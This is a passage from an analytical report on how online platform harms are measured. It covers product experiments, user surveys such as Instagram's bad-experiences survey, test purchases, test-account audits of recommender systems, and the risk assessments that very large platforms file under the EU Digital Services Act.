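The arithmetic above assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome, which isn't true of fraud by private message. Suppose the app gives half its accounts a tool for messaging strangers, and fraudsters with the tool double their output. They write to people in both groups, so both groups lose money at the same rate. The test shows no difference, even though the tool has increased fraud.

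*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same version. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that a method of this kind substantially reduced spillover in experiments on sharing at Kuaishou, a video platform with hundreds of millions of users. Clustering costs precision because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike. With *m* users per cluster and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of

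1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

For clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11. The interval in the ranking example would widen from 0.044–0.076 to about 0.007–0.113 percentage points, and the likely number of extra people exposed would range from 7,000 to 113,000 a week.

Some effects spread too widely for clusters to contain. David Garcia of the University of Konstanz objected that the 2020 election experiments changed feeds for individuals, while polarisation is "a collective phenomenon", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Kalra's experiment has a related limit. Only 1% of the platform's users got the random feed, so creators had no reason to change what they made, as they might if everyone got it.

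### Rare harms and missing tests

Even a large experiment can fail to detect an increase in a very rare harm. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 each week and a new feature raises that rate by a fifth, a one-week test needs about 43 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With a million in each, the company would expect 10 cases in one group and 12 in the other, a gap that chance alone would often produce. Companies can instead measure a more common warning sign, such as messages from unknown adults to children, but the result is useful only to the extent that the sign is linked to the harm.

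The company also decides which outcomes to measure and whether to test at all. YouTube turns on break and bedtime reminders by default for users under 18 and lists them as safety measures in its EU risk assessment. Yet Chapman and Steinberg quote a 2025 internal document that reads, "We don't know if our break and bedtime reminders 'work'". YouTube could find out by withholding the reminders from a random group and comparing late-night viewing. Snap's head of user research testified that the company had never done research on users' experience of addiction or anxiety.

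In a 2020 project by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). The participants knew they had stopped, which may have influenced their answers, and comparing Facebook with no Facebook can't identify which feature caused the harm. Both weaknesses were reasons to run further tests of particular features.

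### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

In May 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* proposed that platforms' risk assessments consider product teams' high-level goals and the aggregated results of their design experiments. The goals show what a team is trying to increase. If a video app's ranking team has a target for viewing time but none for exposure to self-harm clips, a regulator can expect its launch decisions to favour viewing time.

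The proposal does not define "aggregated", and a single average could hide a few harmful launches among hundreds of harmless ones. A more useful summary would list each major test with its harm outcome, the difference between the groups, the interval and the decision. In *Measuring Risk II*, Chapman and Steinberg go further and call for companies to include a standard set of measures of problematic use in their regular A/B tests, combining behavioural data with users' own reports. The OECD's *Social Media Governance* (2025) argues that outside researchers need access to the A/B tests themselves, because the summary data companies provide are not enough.

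No company appears to have answered the May 2025 proposal publicly, but the way companies handle similar information makes their likely objections clear. One is secrecy. Snap blacks out figures in the public version of its risk assessment, including the prevalence of self-harm content and the time minors spend on each feature. Publishing experiment results could also expose unreleased products or help fraudsters find a weak filter. But the Digital Services Act already lets platforms remove confidential information from published reports as long as regulators receive the full version, so secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding results from the Commission.

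The other objection, which defendants have raised in the US lawsuits, is that outsiders may misread internal data. There is some statistical basis for this concern. If a company tests 1,000 changes that have no effect on harm, about 25 will show a statistically significant increase at the usual 95% level. Anyone who saw only those 25 could wrongly conclude that the company had knowingly tested harmful designs. The remedy is to name the main harm outcome in advance, disclose all the tests and repeat those with surprising results. Kalra, for example, publicly registered her experiment in advance.

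A disclosure rule could also discourage testing. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, and Chapman and Steinberg note that internal research is increasingly a basis for liability. Snap, which studied these harms less, had fewer damaging studies to hand over. A rule that requires companies to disclose results therefore needs to require them to run the tests too. Ofcom has taken a step toward this by asking some services to collect safety data when they test changes to recommender systems.

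## Surveys, test purchases and test accounts

Product experiments can be run only if the company agrees to run them and share the results. Without the company's help, outsiders can still survey users about what happened to them, buy goods from a marketplace and have a laboratory test them, or open accounts and record what the platform shows. These methods can detect harms that moderators never logged.

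### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The best-known survey of this kind was Meta's Bad Experiences and EncountersFramework (BEEF). In June and July 2021, Instagram researchers asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience. Slides by Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describe the method. Each person answered five questions chosen at random from the 22, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" The possible answers were yes, in the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; and no. Those who said yes then answered more questions about one of their experiences, including where in the app it happened and whether they knew the other person.

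Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, according to Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reports that 19% saw nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, and Shepparton News reports that about 8% saw someone harm themselves or threaten to. Tansa gives the sample size as 270,000 responses, while Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* gives it as almost 240,000 users. Either number is large enough to make sampling error tiny for the survey as a whole.

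According to the slides, 51.6% of respondents had had at least one of the five experiences they were asked about in the past week. This isn't the share of users who came to harm, because the full list of 22 experiences includes app crashes and seeing too many ads.

### The gap between surveys and prevalence

In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had worked on the survey, testified for US states suing the company. According to MLex (2026), he said Meta's published prevalence for bullying, self-harm and suicide content was around 0.05%, while the share of users who told Meta that content had harmed their mental health was up to 100 times higher. Meta settled later that month without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), so no verdict determined which figure was the better guide.

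Béjar's explanation is that Meta's rules define harm too narrowly. Meta's spokesman replied that the survey did not precisely define an unwanted advance, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition that Reuters reviewed.

Part of the gap needs neither explanation, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey figure is a share of people. If a fraction *p* of views are violating and a user has *v* views in a week, the chance of at least one violating view is

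1 − (1 − *p*)ᵛ

With *p* at 0.05%, the formula gives the share of users who see at least one violation as 4.9% after 100 views, about 100 times the prevalence, and 22% after 500. A hundredfold gap between survey results and prevalence could therefore appear even if every user had a perfect memory and agreed with all of Meta's rules. The formula assumes that violating views are spread evenly across users, which they aren't. If a tenth of users received all of them, at most 10% could truthfully report one.

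The size of the gap is thus weak evidence of whether the rules are too narrow, but other parts of the survey provide stronger evidence. Of the people who reported an unwanted sexual advance, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, which Meta's prevalence sample leaves out. Among girls aged 13 to 15, 27.4% had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts, and most posts with this effect presumably break no rule. Better recall wouldn't add either harm to the prevalence figure.

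Question wording and memory also affect survey results. One question asked about "violent, bloody, or disturbing images" that bothered the user, which would cover news footage that Meta allows. People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, though the separate answer for events more than a week old should have reduced this. Mistaken answers inflate estimates of rare harms most. If 2% of teenagers had received an advance and 5% of the rest said yes in error, the measured rate would be 6.9%. But error is unlikely to explain the entire 13%, because about one teenager in eight would have had to report an advance that hadn't happened that week.

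A later survey found a lower rate than Instagram's 19%, even though Instagram's figure covered only one app and one week. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 from a nationally representative panel and found that 13.5% had seen unwanted sexual images online in the past four weeks. Instagram surveyed younger teenagers, worldwide and four years earlier, and any of those differences might explain its higher figure. With 482 respondents, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. I would trust the order of magnitude more than either percentage.

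Surveys miss some harm as well. Someone who deleted the app after months of harassment isn't there to answer, and a child being groomed may not see the adult's messages as unwanted. A better test would be to ask users one question right after they view an item, then have reviewers label the same item without knowing the answer. If users objected to 1,000 items and reviewers found violations in 50 of them, 95% of the items that bothered people would be allowed under the rules. The company and its critics could then argue about actual posts. Meta says it sees no conflict between the two approaches and acts on both, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*.

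### Using surveys to judge a design

Errors of wording and memory matter less when two randomly chosen groups answer the same question, as do labelling errors in a product experiment. Instagram's researchers surveyed ordinary users and a holdout group that hadn't received the changes one part of the company made that half-year. People who had received the changes were less likely to report disturbing images or trouble posting, and more likely to report worries about data privacy. This comparison comes closer to measuring the design than the raw percentages, which are the focus of most news coverage of BEEF.

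The sample was so large because the researchers wanted to detect a difference of one percentage point. For an experience that 13% of people report, they needed about 18,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each person answered only five of the 22 questions, so each group needed roughly 78,000 people.

Independent surveys have no holdout group, so they must compare services or dates. The University of Southern California's Neely Center has surveyed a panel of US adults since 2023, and its *Social Media Index* (2023) gives a sample of 1,965. The center asks users whether they saw content they considered "bad for the world" in the past 28 days. By January 2025, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users said yes, the two highest rates among 16 services (Motyl, *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*). Some of that difference may come from who chooses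 X and what they look for there. X also lost more than a quarter of its US adult users over the period, and if the most upset people left first, its rate would fall without any change to the service.

Surveys can also cover ordinary use. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 42.8% of teenage TikTok users said the app had disrupted their sleep, compared with 11.3% of those who used text messaging and 0.6% of those who used email. The teenagers judged the cause themselves, so these figures can't establish how much sleep they lose because of TikTok. The figures do suggest where an experiment would be worth running.

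Ofcom surveyed children before and after the UK's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025, first in March and April and again in November and December. Its *Wave 2 survey Technical Report* lists 1,652 respondents aged 11 to 17 for the part on harms, reached through an online panel of parents. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reports that 73% had encountered harmful content in the previous four weeks, little changed from the first wave. They named TikTok most often, at 53%, ahead of YouTube at 36%.

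If the first wave was about as large, chance alone could move the total by three points, so the survey could not detect a small improvement. The measure also doesn't capture how much each child saw, and Pinterest's user reach has the same limitation. According to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*, Ofcom concluded that personalised feeds were the main route to harmful content, while TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children.

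A change in who is surveyed can also make results hard to compare over time. Ofcom's *Experiences of using online services* (2024) describes a separate survey of over 7,000 internet users, run twice a year, whose minimum age rose from 13 to 18 in 2025. If teenagers report more harm than adults, that change alone would have lowered the overall rate of reported harm that year.

### Test purchases

Few buyers on a marketplace can tell that a phone charger is badly insulated before it catches fire, so surveying them is of limited use. Investigators can instead buy chargers and test them. How far the results apply to the rest of the market depends on how the investigators chose the chargers.

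Suppose 30 of 200 chargers drawn at random from the marketplace's complete list fail. The estimated failure rate is 15% of listings, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. But if each dangerous listing sells three times as many units as a safe one, about 35% of the chargers people buy are dangerous. A regulator who cares about exposure should therefore sample by sales, much as prevalence is measured by sampling views.

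Outsiders rarely have a complete list of what a marketplace sells. They usually pick from search results, which the marketplace has ranked, or look for products they already suspect. The US Government Accountability Office did the latter for a 2018 report on counterfeits, buying 47 branded items from third-party sellers on popular shopping sites. Twenty were fake: all 13 cosmetics, six of nine travel mugs, one of ten phone chargers and none of the 15 pairs of shoes. The overall rate of 43% depends on which products the office chose to buy. If it had bought 45 pairs of shoes instead of 15, and all had been genuine, the rate would have been 26%. The office warned against applying its results to the whole market.

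A targeted purchase still proves that a shopper can get a dangerous product, and for something like a toy that can choke a baby, one case may be enough to require action. Targeted purchases can also yield a rate if investigators define the target first. The European Commission, which used test purchases in its case against the marketplace Temu, could draw 200 products at random from the EU's public register of dangerous goods and look for each one on a marketplace. If 60 were on sale, the marketplace's checks would be missing about 30% of products already known to be dangerous, give or take six points. That rate would directly measure how well the checks work, though not what share of all listings are dangerous.

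Test purchases also have practical limits. Laboratory work is expensive, so samples are small. Sellers can replace a listing overnight, and two buyers who order from the same listing may receive goods from different factories.

### Testing whether safety features work

A test account is one that a researcher or regulator runs to record what a service shows or allows. The simplest use is to check a safety feature. For example, a researcher opens one account as a teenager and another as an adult, then tries to use the adult account to send the teenager a message that the service claims to block.

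*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), by Béjar and researchers at the academic group Cybersecurity for Democracy, tested 47 Instagram safety tools. It rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available, nine as working with limitations and eight as working well. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) covers a later report with a similar result for social media more widely.

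Such totals give every tool equal weight, although a block on messages from strangers probably prevents more serious harm than a reminder to take a break. A single failed test shows only that a feature can fail. To estimate how often it fails, the tester has to repeat the test from different accounts and devices.

Researchers can also use test accounts to check what a service tells its users. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites research on TikTok's explanations of why a video appears. TikTok attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A document review would probably have found only that the explanations existed.

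### An audit of recommendations to 13-year-olds

Studying recommendations takes more care, because the feed responds to what the account does. *Deadly by Design* (2022), a much-quoted audit of TikTok by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used eight accounts registered as 13-year-olds, two each in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. In each country, one account had an ordinary girl's name and the other had a username containing "loseweight", to suggest a vulnerable user. On every account, the researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. They recorded the first 30 minutes of each feed and sorted the videos into categories such as eating disorders and self-harm.

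One account received suicide content within 2.6 minutes. The accounts with the vulnerable names received three times as many harmful videos as the ordinary ones, and 12 times as many about self-harm and suicide. TikTok objected that the accounts did not behave like real people.

The comparison between usernames is weaker than the multiples suggest. There were only four pairs, and even if the vulnerable account had fared worse in all four, chance alone would produce that one time in 16. The coding also grouped videos about recovery with videos that encourage harm. Above all, the audit can't show how much the likes changed the feed, because every account liked the harmful topics.

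Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) compared TikTok accounts that had shown an interest in mental health with accounts that had not. Amnesty and its partners ran more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the US. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to the interested accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the volume shown to the others. The comparison makes this much better evidence that TikTok's system supplies more distressing material to children who seem distressed. The test doesn't establish how many real children behave like these accounts.

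### Recommendations or users' own choices

Researchers have long disputed whether recommender systems drive people towards harmful material or mostly give them what they would have sought anyway. Most of the careful work concerns politics on YouTube. Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 test accounts there and found that the further an account followed the recommendations, the more of them came from extremist or conspiratorial channels. Recommendations from such channels never exceeded 2.5% of the total, but 36.1% of the accounts received at least one, another case of a small share of items reaching a large share of users.

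In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about YouTube, finding that its recommender had, if anything, a moderating effect once they accounted for people's own choices. They built sets of automated accounts that first watched the same videos as a real person. One account in each set then kept copying that person's choices, while the others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations had less partisan viewing than the one that copied the person, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

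The studies disagree less than they seem to, because each uses a different comparison. Haroon and colleagues examined what YouTube recommends to an account with a given history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared its recommendations with what the person went on to choose. Kalra compared a personalised feed with a random one and found the personalised feed worse on average. A recommender can show someone more extreme material than a random feed would and still show less than that person would find alone, so any claim that an algorithm amplifies harm should name its baseline. In *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA*, Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) define amplification relative to "a neutral or alternative baseline".

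The YouTube result has limits. A real person's viewing history reflects years of earlier recommendations, so the choices it records aren't independent of the system. The result is also weak evidence about a 13-year-old on a feed that starts the next clip automatically, because it comes from adults choosing political videos. For children, the distinction between what the user chose and what the system promoted may also matter less. If a girl lingers on videos about self-harm and the feed supplies more, it has followed her choice, but a careful provider could still have foreseen the danger.

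### Where test accounts fail

Scripted accounts often behave unlike real users. A bot that watches every self-harm video to the end and skips everything else gives the recommendation system a far clearer signal than a teenager who also watches football and cat videos. Scripts based on real viewing histories are more realistic, but they require people to hand over sensitive data, which is especially hard to justify with vulnerable children. Account settings and session length may seem minor, but Solarova and colleagues note that they can change an audit's conclusions.

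Personalisation adds noise to test-account results. Two accounts that follow the same script may see different videos because the platform has put them in different product experiments or is trying out new material on one of them. Researchers can measure this noise by running pairs of identical accounts. If the share of harmful content typically differs by four percentage points within a pair, a five-point gap between one "vulnerable" account and one control is weak evidence of a real difference.

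Adding accounts would help far more than recording more videos on each one, because videos on the same feed resemble one another. If 40 accounts record 200 videos each and the correlation within an account is 0.1, the clustering formula used for product experiments shows that the 8,000 videos carry about as much information as 380 independent ones.

Platforms also look for fake accounts, and they can't easily distinguish a researcher's test accounts from a spammer's. They may close the test accounts, require a phone number or limit what new accounts can do. Test accounts that stay open may no longer get the feed an ordinary user sees. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues recommend combining experiments of this kind with observation of real use, because no single method measures both the severity and the likelihood of a risk.

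Observing real users can also conflict with a platform's terms. In 2021 the German research group AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram in which volunteers recorded their own feeds with a browser add-on. Facebook had told the group that the project broke its rules on automated data collection, and AlgorithmWatch decided it couldn't risk a lawsuit.

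## What very large platforms report under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their own risks every year and publish the results. The companies have much better data than outsiders, who have to infer these risks from surveys, purchases and test accounts. Yet the published assessments consist mostly of ratings and descriptions of safeguards, with few figures that would help a reader check them.

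### Articles 34, 35 and 42

Article 34 names four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including free expression, privacy and the rights of the child
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and physical and mental well-being

Providers must examine how their algorithms, content moderation, terms and their enforcement, advertising systems and data practices influence these risks. For a clip promoting a fake investment fund, the short-video app's provider would have to assess whether the app's ranking spreads the clip, how often moderators miss it, and whether the advertising tools help the fraudster find people with savings. This list doesn't mention autoplay, but the duty covers the design of the whole service, and the Act's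 preamble refers to designs that may cause addictive behaviour.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures and lists eleven kinds, from changing a service's design to labelling deepfakes. Providers must consider how the measures affect fundamental rights, since a filter that blocks more hate speech may also block people who quote it to object to it.

A provider must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. After people used X's chatbot Grok to produce nude images of women and children, the Commission required X to submit an extra assessment of the chatbot, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*.

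Under Article 42, the provider sends its assessment to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established. It must publish the assessment within three months of receiving that year's independent audit, so a report finished in August usually appears in late November. Providers published their first assessments, from 2023, only in November 2024, together with their second. The European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for relying on a general presumption of non-disclosure when someone requested X's 2023 assessment, but the Commission did not follow her recommendation to reconsider.

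Even published reports can be hard to collect. According to Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive*, the archive cannot track Wikipedia's 2024 report, which is a web page inside a ZIP file, and its software fails to fetch Zalando's reports.

### From a list of risks to a remaining risk level

In most assessments, the company lists its risks, scores the severity and probability of each as if there were no safeguards, describes its safeguards, then scores each risk again with them in place. The first score is the *inherent risk* and the second is the *residual risk*. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* describes how Facebook divided eight categories of risk into 19 problem areas and then into 122 separate risks, each with both scores.

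*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares how social media companies scored illegal content in their 2024 reports. A higher tier means a greater risk.

| Service | Type of illegal content | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | All types | Medium | Low |
| Facebook | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
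| Facebook | Intellectual property violations | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Intellectual property violations | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |

Pinterest reached its medium rating by scoring probability as 2 ("possible") and severity as 3 ("significant") on four-level scales. Facebook placed both child sexual abuse material and intellectual property violations in tier 2. Either Facebook's safeguards had made abuse material extremely rare, or tier 2 covers a very wide range of harm. A regulator can't tell which without knowing how many people were exposed.

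Scores like these are ranks, and arithmetic on ranks can mislead. Suppose a company multiplies a fraud's probability level by its severity level to get a risk score. Probability levels 1 to 4 mean that the fraud affects 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 users per million, and severity levels 1 to 4 mean that each victim loses £10, £100, £1,000 or £10,000.

| Fraud | Probability level | Severity level | Score | Expected loss per million users |
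|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | £10,000 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | £1,000 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6 | £10,000 |

Fraud A gets the same score as fraud B, although A costs ten times as much, and a lower score than fraud C, which costs the same as A. Adding the levels would fix this example, because each step multiplies the harm by ten, but it wouldn't work for a scale with uneven steps. Publishing the estimates behind the levels would avoid the problem.

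The severity scales also differ between companies. Watolla found that Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five, while Google used no scale. Google considered how many people a harm affects and whether it is reversible. Meta and TikTok also considered who the victims are. A risk rated "medium" on one service may therefore be rated "high" on another.

The inherent score is hard to check because nobody has run Facebook without moderation. Tier 5 is therefore an informed guess, and the drop to tier 2 depends on a second guess about how well the safeguards work. For less dangerous risks, a company could measure a safeguard's effect instead of guessing by withholding it from a small group of users.

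This scoring method can also hide the effect of design. Suppose autoplay raises a video app's inherent risk of lost sleep from tier 3 to tier 4, and bedtime reminders bring it back to tier 3. In the assessment, the reminders count as a one-tier improvement. A competitor that never introduced autoplay stays at tier 3 throughout and shows no improvement, although its users are no worse off. To avoid this, a company would have to score the service with and without each risky feature and each safeguard.

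### Outputs, effort and effects

Some assessments include measurements as well as scores. These may describe outputs, such as the share of posts that break a rule, or effort, such as the number of posts a company labelled. Neither kind measures how much a feature or safeguard changed the amount of harm, which is needed to judge whether mitigation is "effective".

The best output figures come from random samples. Sekwenz and colleagues examined 19 first-round reports and singled out Snapchat's as the best practice. Snapchat sampled content at random every day, estimated the share that broke its rules or the law, and stated a margin of error of ±5%. If that means five percentage points, about 385 items are enough, but if the true rate were 0.05%, a sample that small would contain no violations more than four times out of five. If it means 5% of the rate itself, estimating a rate that low would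 take about 3 million items.

Other companies gave less detail. YouTube used human reviewers to estimate the violations that its automated systems had missed, and LinkedIn sampled automated decisions weekly or monthly to see how many were correct. Neither gave a sample size, though YouTube called its samples "statistically significant". Meta mentioned "continuous testing". TikTok checked top-rated videos for election misinformation, which is a sensible way to find falsehoods with a large audience but can't produce a rate for the whole service.

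The 2026 reports cover generative AI much more than earlier ones did. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X discussed this mainly as a risk from images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating images made with X's own chatbot, Grok. Counting such images on X would measure outputs, but measuring the effect of design would require estimating how many of them Grok produced and how many fewer images people would have made without it.

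TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. This figure measures TikTok's effort, and Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether the labels covered all the synthetic content on the platform. They would cover about 95% of AI-generated videos if users had posted 80 million, but only 9% if users had posted 800 million. Even a complete count would not show whether labels stop viewers from being deceived.

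Take-up figures can put an upper limit on a feature's possible effect, as with TikTok's screen-time breaks. Snap's 2025 assessment mentions Family Center, its set of parental controls, more than 40 times, but the Commission would have learned more from its take-up rate. The Knight Georgetown Institute reports that, according to litigation documents, 0.33% of teenage users had enrolled.

The institute also found that Snap's and YouTube's internal studies used behavioural data and users' own reports to examine late-night use, sleep disruption and regret. Very little of this appears in their published EU assessments, so companies' inability to measure these things does not fully explain the gaps.

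### Blaming misuse, overlooking design

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covers four companies, of which only Google explicitly considered the risk that a service "stimulates behavioural addictions in children". Google listed YouTube's break and bedtime reminders as mitigation but gave no evidence that they worked. Facebook's 95-page report used the phrase "problematic use" once. TikTok described its screen-time tools without acknowledging that its own design might be why people need them.

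In its report, X named a risk that heavy use of social media leads to depression and self-harm, and in response cited its ban on posts that encourage suicide or self-harm. The ban may protect people from those posts, but it does nothing to reduce heavy use. A reader can spot this mismatch between the risk and the response without any data.

Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, found a similar pattern in how platforms treat elections. Google mostly described risks as misuse of its services by bad actors, and all the companies they reviewed wrote very little about how recommender systems shape political debate. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although Instagram has a younger audience and relies more on images and influencers. TikTok put election risks in its top-priority tier but called their impact moderate.

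Whether a company attributes a risk to misuse or to design affects how it responds. A company that blames fraud only on fraudsters will look for more accounts to ban, but one that also asks why strangers can send 1,000 messages a day to new users may lower the limit. X warned in its 2024 report that "bad actors may stay a step ahead", which is true of fraud and manipulation but doesn't explain harms that involve no bad actor, such as an ordinary teenager staying on a platform until three in the morning.

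Later rounds did not resolve these problems. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) found no substantive progress on elections and public debate in the reports companies published in late 2025. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reviewed three rounds and concluded in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the assessments, in their current form, were unlikely to provide meaningful accountability. ECNL gives the example of TikTok, which said it had "assessed residual risk to be Medium" for fundamental rights but gave no substantive information on how it reached that rating.

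Companies also change or drop measures after reporting them. X had listed blocking among its protections against gender-based violence, but in 2024 it changed the feature so that blocked accounts could still see a user's public posts. According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, LinkedIn's 2025 report removed references to earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity, while TikTok disclosed more about hate speech and elections. An assessment would be more useful if it listed the safeguards the company had weakened that year and estimated the effect, so that readers didn't have to compare two long documents.

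The clearest improvement in 2026 concerns children. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added two risks: access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected this justification. The disagreement concerns a specific design choice, and both sides could test part of it by measuring where users go when a site in one country starts checking ages.

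### The European Board's yearly overview

Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to publish a yearly overview with the Commission. The overview must identify the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best practices for reducing them. The Board published its first overview in November 2025 and adopted its second on 1 July 2026.

The second, from the European Board for Digital Services (2026), covers reports from 25 services and gives particular attention to children. The Board warns that business models built on maximising time spent can lead companies to make design choices that worsen the risks. It says readers should not treat the measures it lists as "best" or even "good" practices, and it does not judge whether any company complies with the law.

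Watolla criticised the first overview for mostly summarising what companies and campaign groups had written. It did not examine how common each risk was across services or countries, or whether the listed measures were proportionate and effective. It also often left unclear which source supported which claim, so readers could not trace a risk back to the platform where it was observed.

Watolla also argues, less convincingly, that the Board covered only harms that had already occurred, although the law includes foreseeable ones. She cites the Board's statement that the overview "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", but this more naturally means that the Board was not claiming the listed harms had happened.

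The Board has a reasonable excuse for not naming best practices, since companies have published hardly any evidence that a measure such as a screen-time reminder works better than the alternatives. Future editions will cover best practices in more detail as data on effectiveness become available, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. But the data may not become available unless someone asks for them in a usable form. The Board could start by listing which companies have tested each common measure, what outcome they measured and what they found. Many entries would probably be blank, and publishing the list with those gaps would put pressure on companies to fill them.

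### Common measures or a method for each service

The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that consistent and reliable metrics would considerably strengthen the risk assessments. Reich and Calabrese want the Commission to set standard risk categories, require a minimum amount of numerical data, and specify what companies must examine in their recommender systems. Wikipedia is one of the regulated services, and its donation-funded host, the Wikimedia Foundation, also calls for harmonised risk assessments in Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act*.

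Companies have good reasons to use different methods for different services. A marketplace can measure the share of purchases that are dangerous goods, while the relevant measure for a messaging feature is how often users receive unwanted contact. Wikipedia has no personalised video feed to test. The contents list of Google (2025) includes a separate risk profile for each service. The profile for Google Shopping covers merchant vetting, which would make little sense for most YouTube videos. X (2025) describes its measures as proportional to its capacity. Even the Board's second overview, which sorts measures by type of service, has no category for Google Maps or Wikipedia.

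Rigid requirements could also make companies miss new risks. Reich and Calabrese accept that, without a template in the first rounds, companies may have raised issues they would have overlooked under a fixed structure. Snapchat's new entry covers the recruitment of children into crime, a risk that a list drawn up in 2023 might have left out.

These arguments justify different measures for a marketplace and a video feed, but not for TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, which all recommend short videos to teenagers. Meta's near-identical reports for Facebook and Instagram also weaken the claim that companies tailor their methods to each service. I would require services of the same type to report a few common measures, such as the share of teenagers who see self-harm content in a week, and let each company add measures for its own risks. To make the results comparable, the companies would also have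 to agree on what counts as self-harm content and how to sample it.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act names the four groups of risk but never defines "systemic risk", and Watolla found that very few companies define it themselves. Common measures would not resolve this, because the groups can conflict. Reich and Calabrese observe that X treats restrictions on content as systemic risks in themselves, while other companies treat them mainly as safeguards. The Act partly supports X's view, since Article 34 lists free expression among the rights that a service may harm.

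Pressure to reduce one risk can therefore increase another. Suppose users post 10 million items, 10,000 of them hateful, and the company can choose between two filters.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of remaining posts that are hateful | 0.05% | 0.02% |

The strict filter is much better if the only measure is the share of hateful posts. But it removes nearly ten additional harmless posts for each additional hateful one, including some jokes, news reports and complaints about racism. A common measure that covers only hateful posts would push every company towards the strict filter. Requiring companies to report both kinds of error would show the trade-off, but someone would still have to decide how many wrongful removals are acceptable to keep one hateful post from staying up.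 That decision is political, and Klonick's worry about giving an agency power over an undefined standard of "quality" applies to it.

Elections are even harder to reduce to a rate. Romania's constitutional court annulled an election after civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying one candidate and the intelligence services alleged an influence operation. TikTok's risk assessment had devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Nobody can rerun the election without TikTok to see who would have won, and X similarly argues that a platform's influence on elections is difficult to establish.

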